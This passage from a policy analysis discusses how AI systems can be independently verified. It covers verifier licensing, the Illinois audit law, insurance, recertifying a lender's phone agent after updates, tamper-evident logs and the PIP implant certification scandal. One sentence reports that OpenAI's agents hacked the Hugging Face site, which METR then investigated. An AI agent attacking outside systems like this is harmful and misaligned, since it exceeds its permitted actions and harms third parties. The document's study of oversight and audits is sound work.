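The developer would still choose and pay its IVO under all these schemes. LawAI calls this the key design flaw, because an IVO that upsets its clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. California bans payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different IVO the next year.

Fathom replies that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". New York State has a similar system for car emissions. It licenses private garages to test cars, sets the emissions limits itself and can revoke a licence. In a 2013 study of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The threat of losing a licence evidently didn't prevent this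 leniency, though the state also restricted the price of a test, which may have left leniency as one of the few ways to compete.

Revocation works only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal the difference. Suppose a careful IVO's client has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient IVO's client has a 0.5% chance. After ten years, the careful IVO would have about a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one about a 95% chance, so the government could learn almost nothing from their records before a catastrophe happened.

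Phone agents make many more mistakes, so the method suits them better. If a supervisor read transcripts of 2,000 real calls from each verifier's clients, it would expect to find two leaks if 0.1% of calls had one, and 20 if 1% did. It could identify the lenient verifier within weeks. The method would also work for the hardship rule, once the supervisor had defined a hardship case.

The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for the lack of catastrophes by letting the official order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If the official chose which findings to reassess at random, this would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat. But the bill also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This is probably because no small organisation could survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster. An IVO that was merely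 careless would therefore risk only its licence.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois mandated audits without licensing verifiers. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Act's main terms. The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most capable models. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An independent third party must audit each developer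 every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, examines its internal controls and explains every deviation.

Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of such models and be free from specified conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the FRONTIER Act, which includes a similar annual audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but the developer can still choose its auditor and replace one it finds too strict.

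The Illinois law also gives auditors rights of access. The federal bill is more specific. It gives them timely access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, but lets the developer restrict their note-taking and require them to work on its premises. These restrictions are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they make the auditor's work harder to re-check later.

Publication is the strongest part of the Illinois law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Buyers of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, by comparison, normally see no audit report. But publication also gives developers a good reason to prefer an auditor who words criticism gently. Cooley warns them that a report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits.

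The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a developer that just meets the Act's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Few people will train as AI auditors until someone is required to hire them. That is one response to the most obvious objection to the Illinois law, which Bramwell (2026) presents in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*: the law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. The Act also gave auditors almost 18 months to prepare, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit first. The early reports may still be thin, because the Act refers to "generally accepted" auditing standards and AI currently has few. A legislature could specify how deep the audit must go by requiring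 one of the AI Assurance Levels.

Congress may stop the Illinois audits before they begin. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic AI risks, and it names the Illinois law as a target. The federal audit would replace the one Illinois requires.

### The White House accord

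On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. Under the accord, the companies should watch for risks, set up safeguards and have outside assessors check that the safeguards work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings.

Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound. A fixed definition might have excluded good evaluators, many of whom come from research and have no auditing credentials. That is a reason to define competence broadly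 rather than leave it undefined, and it doesn't explain why the accord omits conflicts of interest.

It can be hard to say whether a verifier is independent, as a recent investigation of OpenAI shows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the work used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could easily replace a gift of that size, and an AI reviewer may share blind spots with a model from the same family, though neither fact suggests that METR's findings were biased. Under California's law, the agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the firm it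 assesses, and it will have to decide whether free credits count.

### What a bank or hospital could learn from these audits

Suppose the lender's phone agent ran on a model from a developer that Illinois requires to be audited. From the published report, the lender would learn whether the developer follows its own safety plan, how it protects the model from tampering and whether its internal controls work. This would help the lender choose a supplier, because a developer that repeatedly ignores its own written procedures is probably careless in other ways too.

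The report would not cover whether the agent checks a caller's identity. A leaked account balance is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and so is a hospital system's omission of a drug allergy from a patient's notes, even if the patient dies. The auditor also examines the developer, while many of the failures that matter to a bank or hospital come from the instructions, tools and records that someone else has connected to the model. The duty doesn't apply to vendors with revenue under $500 million, which includes most software vendors.

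A bank supervisor could still adapt the design. It could require an annual audit of customer-facing agents, with every deviation explained and a redacted report published within 30 days. The audit would cover rules on identity checks and hardship instead of catastrophic risk.

### Putting an insurer's money behind the assessment

LawAI's alternative to IVOs is to make AI developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would inspect the developer, set a premium and pay any claims. If it overlooked a serious fault, it would lose its own money, whereas an auditor that missed the same fault would already have collected its fee. The developer would still choose the insurer, but an insurer that attracted clients by being lenient would have to cover their losses.

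There are good precedents for insurers inspecting what they cover. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded. LawAI also draws an argument from fire insurance. A fireproof house protects the neighbours too, but its owner has little reason to pay for that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street does have a reason, because it saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread.

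The idea works well for the lender's identity rule. Suppose the agent takes a million calls a year and leaks account data in 0.1% of them. If one leak in 50 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $5,000, the insurer pays $100,000 a year. Cutting the leak rate to 0.01% would save it $90,000 of that, so it has a reason to pay for thorough testing or to insist that the vendor pay for it.

Rare disasters are much harder to insure in this way. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million expects to lose $500,000 a year, so its incentive to prevent the disaster reflects only a twentieth of the expected harm. It may also collect premiums for decades before anyone discovers that it misjudged the risk.

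Losses can also happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 200 lenders, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about four claims a year and will rarely see more than ten. If all 200 lenders use the same vendor's agent and one bad update causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $200 million in the other. Having capital at stake doesn't guarantee that insurers will judge such risks well. Before 2008, the insurer AIG sold protection on mortgage securities that then lost value all at once, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue it.

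Supporters have proposed ways to spread the largest losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. This would give them a reason to monitor their competitors, and they might set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Trout (2024) would have the government insure AI disasters and charge developers a risk-based fee for each training run. American nuclear operators already combine these ideas. Each buys private cover, and all of them must contribute if an accident costs more than that. But a government agency that sets the price of risk rarely has its own money at stake as an insurer does, which removes much of the original advantage of using insurers.

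Insurers can also avoid AI losses by refusing to cover them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this retreat mainly to a lack of information, since insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. A law could forbid such exclusions in compulsory policies, but insurers might then decline to sell those policies, and a lender that couldn't find cover would have to switch off its agent. That may be the right result if the agent is dangerous, but it would be a poor one if insurers refused cover only because they lacked data.

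Insurers have little claims data on AI agents. An insurer that covered 500 agents for a year and received five claims could conclude only that the true yearly rate was probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. A premium based on that estimate could be several times too high or too low, and many of the agents would have changed by the next year. Test results can fill part of the gap by measuring how often an agent breaks a rule, but they don't show how many violations lead to claims. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers could price the risk but had not learned to verify their clients' controls.

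The most serious objection is that an insurer wants to prevent claims, which is different from preventing harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that AI developers are currently liable only if an injured person can prove that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. As with AIUC's insurance, missed hardship cases would rarely lead to a claim. If 20,000 callers a year are in hardship and the agent fails to transfer 5% of them, 1,000 borrowers miss out on help, and the insurer probably pays nothing.

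A legislature could change this by setting a fixed payment for each missed case, so that borrowers wouldn't have to prove a loss. At $200 each, the 1,000 cases would cost the insurer $200,000 a year if somebody found them. The insurer would save money if the agent missed fewer borrowers, but also if the agent's mistakes stayed hidden, so the supervisor would still have to re-check a sample of calls.

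## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes or fails

An insurer can raise the premium when an agent gets worse, but a certificate stays the same until somebody suspends it. Suppose a product certifier tested version 4.2 of the lender's phone agent and certified that it meets a limit on early disclosure of account data. That result can go out of date in four ways. The vendor may update the model. The lender may edit the agent's instructions or connect it to a new tool. The callers may change, for instance if interest rates rise and more of them fall behind on repayments. Or the lender may rewrite its policy, so that an agent that perfectly follows the old one now breaks the rules. A certifier that only watches for new version numbers will miss changes in callers or policy, because these can happen without any change to the software.

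### An update to the lender's agent

Suppose the vendor replaces the model overnight and calls the result version 4.3. The new model scores better on the vendor's general tests, partly because it gives more information. It is also more likely to tell callers which of their identity details was wrong, which helps impostors.

The vendor knows about the update but probably not about this side effect, and the lender hears of the update only if its contract requires the vendor to announce changes. The ISO/IEC rules for product certifiers require clients to report changes that may affect whether they still meet the criteria. But the client here is the vendor, which believes it has improved the agent and could honestly decide there is nothing to report.

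The vendor should rerun the staged calls before releasing an update. The lender should then repeat some of them on the installed agent, because the vendor can't fully reproduce the lender's instructions, customer records and handoffs. The certifier has to decide which of the old results still hold, and can suspend the certificate in the meantime. Suspending the certificate doesn't take the agent off the phones, so the lender has to do that itself or its supervisor has to order it to. The lender can go back to version 4.2 only if the vendor has kept a working copy.

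EU law is more specific about high-risk systems that hold a notified body's certificate. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, which the provider can appeal. It must also report the suspension to the authority that designated it (SpringLex, *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*, 2024). If the body loses its designation, the authority has three months to report on how this affects the body's certificates, and must order the body to suspend or withdraw any it issued wrongly, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*.

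None of this covers the phone agent, so the vendor, the lender and the certifier have to agree by contract on who can suspend the certificate, what evidence that requires, and who must be told.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning while in use, if the provider defined and assessed them beforehand. The EU's general guidance on products doesn't require repeating tests on parts that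 a modification didn't affect.

The test is easy to apply to a big redesign but hard to apply to ordinary maintenance. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer retrains the model on the past year's applications, gets a new underlying model from the vendor, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code.

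Providers can also make more later changes count as "foreseen" by writing the first assessment broadly. An assessor should therefore ask for test evidence on each type of change the provider wants to include.

Schnurr generally wants routine updates to stay outside the test. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and this position suits vendors. It is still reasonable up to a point, because vendors would put off repairs if they had to pay for a new assessment after each one. But small changes add up. Suppose the certifier must reassess the agent when an update raises the share of missed hardship cases by more than one percentage point. Six updates that each add half a point would raise the share from 2% to 5% without triggering a reassessment. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on accumulated updates. Comparing each version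 with the one the certifier tested would be simpler, and would trigger a reassessment at the third update.

An update to one system can also impair another that nobody has changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's software uses those scores to set alarms on the ward. The first vendor retrains its model, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm software was validated with the old scores and may now warn too late. Each vendor could truthfully report that it had made no substantial modification, and only the hospital can test the two systems together.

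The FDA deals with planned changes more explicitly. A manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, an option that Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the training data, the tests, the results a new version must reach and how users will receive it. The manufacturer also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

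A certifier could approve a similar plan for the phone agent. The vendor could replace the model if the new version made at most one early disclosure in 3,000 newly written calls and missed no more hardship cases than version 4.2. Letting the agent alter repayment plans would require a new assessment. Because the vendor would run the tests, the certifier would have to re-check some of them. It would also need a record of every attempt, because a vendor that tries ten faulty versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

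The third option is to retest on fixed dates. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses and five years for products, and an extension requires a reassessment. A vendor that updates its agent every month would release 48 versions in four years. Quarterly tests, which AIUC-1 requires, would cover only one version in three. But a test on a fixed date can catch problems that no update caused, such as a new fraud technique.

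| | AI Act's modification test | FDA-style change plan | Fixed-interval retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | A significant change outside the plan | The date |
| Who first decides whether it applies | The provider | The manufacturer | Nobody needs to |
| What it handles well | Large redesigns | Frequent, predictable updates | Changes in callers or their behaviour |
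| What it can miss | Small changes that add up | Side effects that the agreed tests don't cover | Versions released between tests |

An agent that changes every month probably needs both a change plan and a full retest at least once a year.

### Records from real calls

Between tests, the best evidence about the agent is the record of its real calls. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and financial firms keep them with the other records that financial law requires. A useful log would include the agent's version, its instructions at the time, every tool call and its result, and every handoff. The lender could then plot early disclosures by version and see whether they rose sharply with version 4.3.

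Someone could rewrite an ordinary log after a complaint. To make such changes visible, a program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each record and combine the hashes into a single code for the day. Changing one word in one record would change the day's code. If the vendor sends that code to an outsider every night, an auditor can later recalculate it from the log and compare the two. This exposes changes made after the code was sent, but not records that were false from the start, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top evidence grade only to records made inside secure hardware.

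An unaltered log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a service that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been partial, and 74 of these had stopped exactly at its limit of about 8 megabytes. The hashes were correct, but only for the part the service had read. If the phone agent's log stopped recording each call after 20 minutes, it would miss the end of the longest calls, which probably include many hardship cases. A certifier can check for gaps by comparing the log with a count the vendor doesn't control, such as the phone company's record of the number and length of calls.

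Incident reports add cases that somebody has already noticed. The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, such as serious harm to a person's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. Reports usually go to the market surveillance authority. Under amendments that the European Parliament and Council passed in July 2026, they go to the AI Office if it supervises the system, and the Office passes the information on. The phone agent's vendor has no such duty. But if the agent leaked a balance, the lender would generally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under EU data protection law. A missed hardship case would normally trigger neither report.

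Providers of high-risk systems must also write a plan for monitoring each system after sale and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission has to publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for credit-scoring models begin. The Act originally called for a compulsory template, but legislators made it voluntary so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations. This will make the plans harder to compare, though a supervisor could partly offset this by asking every lender for the same few figures.

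### Dividing the work

A sensible contract for the phone agent would divide the duties roughly as follows.

| | Vendor | Lender | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | Tests it, describes it and gives notice | Tests the installed agent | Approves the change plan |
| In daily use | Records tool calls and protects the logs | Reads a sample of calls and reports faults | Re-checks a sample that it chooses itself |
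| After a serious fault | Fixes it or restores the old version | Restricts or switches off the agent and tells its supervisor | Suspends or restricts the certificate |

The lender and the certifier both depend on the vendor's cooperation, which the amended Article 25 of the AI Act makes compulsory in some cases. The vendor must give documents and test access to a lender that turns the agent into a high-risk system. Article 25 also requires the provider of any high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models.

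Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't appear to require a firm that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider. Schnurr also finds it unclear whether a vendor that escaped the first duty to help by forbidding high-risk uses could still owe help as a component supplier. Article 25 gives the provider of the high-risk system access, so a private certifier needs a contract to get the same access.

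### The PIP breast implants

Europe's best-known case of a certificate that stayed in force during a fraud is that of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system and its implant design. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design in March 2004 and again in May 2009. The design specified a silicone gel from the supplier NuSil.

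From October 2002, PIP filled implants with a different gel that it had not declared. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the authorities advised women to have the implants removed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive documents about the declared gel and systematically hid all evidence of the undeclared one. The company adds that its job was to check procedures, not finished products. The criminal courts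 convicted PIP's managers and found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

PIP's purchasing records showed that it bought no NuSil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. TÜV argued in court that comparing the two figures would have been complicated, because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and might have had gel in stock. That could explain one year of low purchases, but PIP's purchases had already collapsed in 2002. TÜV also argued that reported ruptures stayed at around 0.04%, about average for the industry, until late 2009. If that is right, a certifier that only monitored complaints would have seen no sign of the problem for seven years.

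### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected the claim, partly because it thought that TÜV's contract with PIP was not meant to protect patients and that extending its protection to them would extend a certifier's liability indefinitely. Germany's federal court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what notified bodies must do.

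The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages. The German federal court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw no evidence that should have alerted TÜV.

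French courts reached the opposite result after several reversals. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, and women who had received damages faced having to repay them. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling and held that vigilance is an obligation (Medical Xpress, 2018). TÜV had paid €5.7 million by then.

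In a separate case in February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women. It rejected those of another 6,205 because their documents didn't show that they had the certified model, according to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each, which comes to about €40 million. In May the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, but only from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

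The Cour de cassation reviewed these rulings in May 2023. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, whereas TÜV stressed that the court had quashed all or part of the rulings and sent the case to another appeal court. Both accounts are partly right. The judges agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants called for a surprise visit, but they found contradictions over dates in the rulings. The Aix court, for example, had blamed TÜV for certified implants made from April 2001, before the fraud started, although it thought TÜV should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004.

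The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) adds that auditors from TÜV's French sister company played down the faults they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP. The ruling also allows women outside the EU to claim, because the CE mark inspires trust there too. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more rulings from 2024 in which the court held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make such inspections.

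The 6,205 rejected claims suggest that users of AI systems could have their claims rejected too. If the phone agent leaked a customer's balance, the customer might have to prove which version took the call, and could do so only with the log.

### Visits without warning

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies for medical devices make unannounced audits at least once every three years, with at least two auditors. The recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, responded to differences in how the bodies interpreted their duties. The EU's 2017 medical-device law then made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and required the auditors to test a sample of devices. For the riskiest devices, it also requires notified bodies to compare, where appropriate, the materials a manufacturer bought with the number of devices it made, a check that could have allowed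 TÜV's auditors to expose PIP.

The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but has no explicit rule on unannounced ones. Unannounced audits of a phone agent would cost very little. The certifier could call the lender's ordinary number, then ask for the logs of those calls and check that they match what it heard.

### How liability changes a certifier's behaviour

Suppose a certifier charges $50,000 to assess an agent and has a 1% chance of missing a fault that leads to $2 million in claims. If it is liable for the full amount, it has to add $20,000 to its price to cover expected claims. It also has a reason to test more carefully, because an extra $8,000 of testing that halves the chance of a miss would save it $10,000 in expected claims. If its contract limits its liability to its fee, the same testing saves it only $250, so it has no financial reason to do it. The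 limit would have to be at least $1.6 million, or 32 times the fee, for the extra testing to pay for itself.

Full liability can also drive certifiers away. A certifier with $5 million in assets can't pay a $40 million claim, so victims go without the other $35 million, and that part of the claim gives the certifier no further reason to be careful. It may refuse vendors whose agents take millions of calls, or certify only the rules that are easiest to test. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from around 80 to below 60 in the years after the PIP scandal, although stricter checks by the authorities probably explain more of the drop than the lawsuits do.

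The legal test for negligence may matter as much as the amount. The German courts concluded that the certifier had received no warning, while the French courts concluded that its auditors had looked at the purchasing records and missed what was in them. If certifiers are liable only for ignoring warning signs they have come across, they can reduce their legal risk by not looking. Compulsory checks remove that advantage. A scheme for AI agents could require surprise calls and a comparison of the logs with the phone bill. It could limit a certifier's liability for honest mistakes to what it can insure, but set no limit if the certifier skipped a required check or ignored what it found.

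The AI Act has no rule on when an injured person can claim against a notified body, so national courts would probably have to decide this again, and could again disagree with each other.
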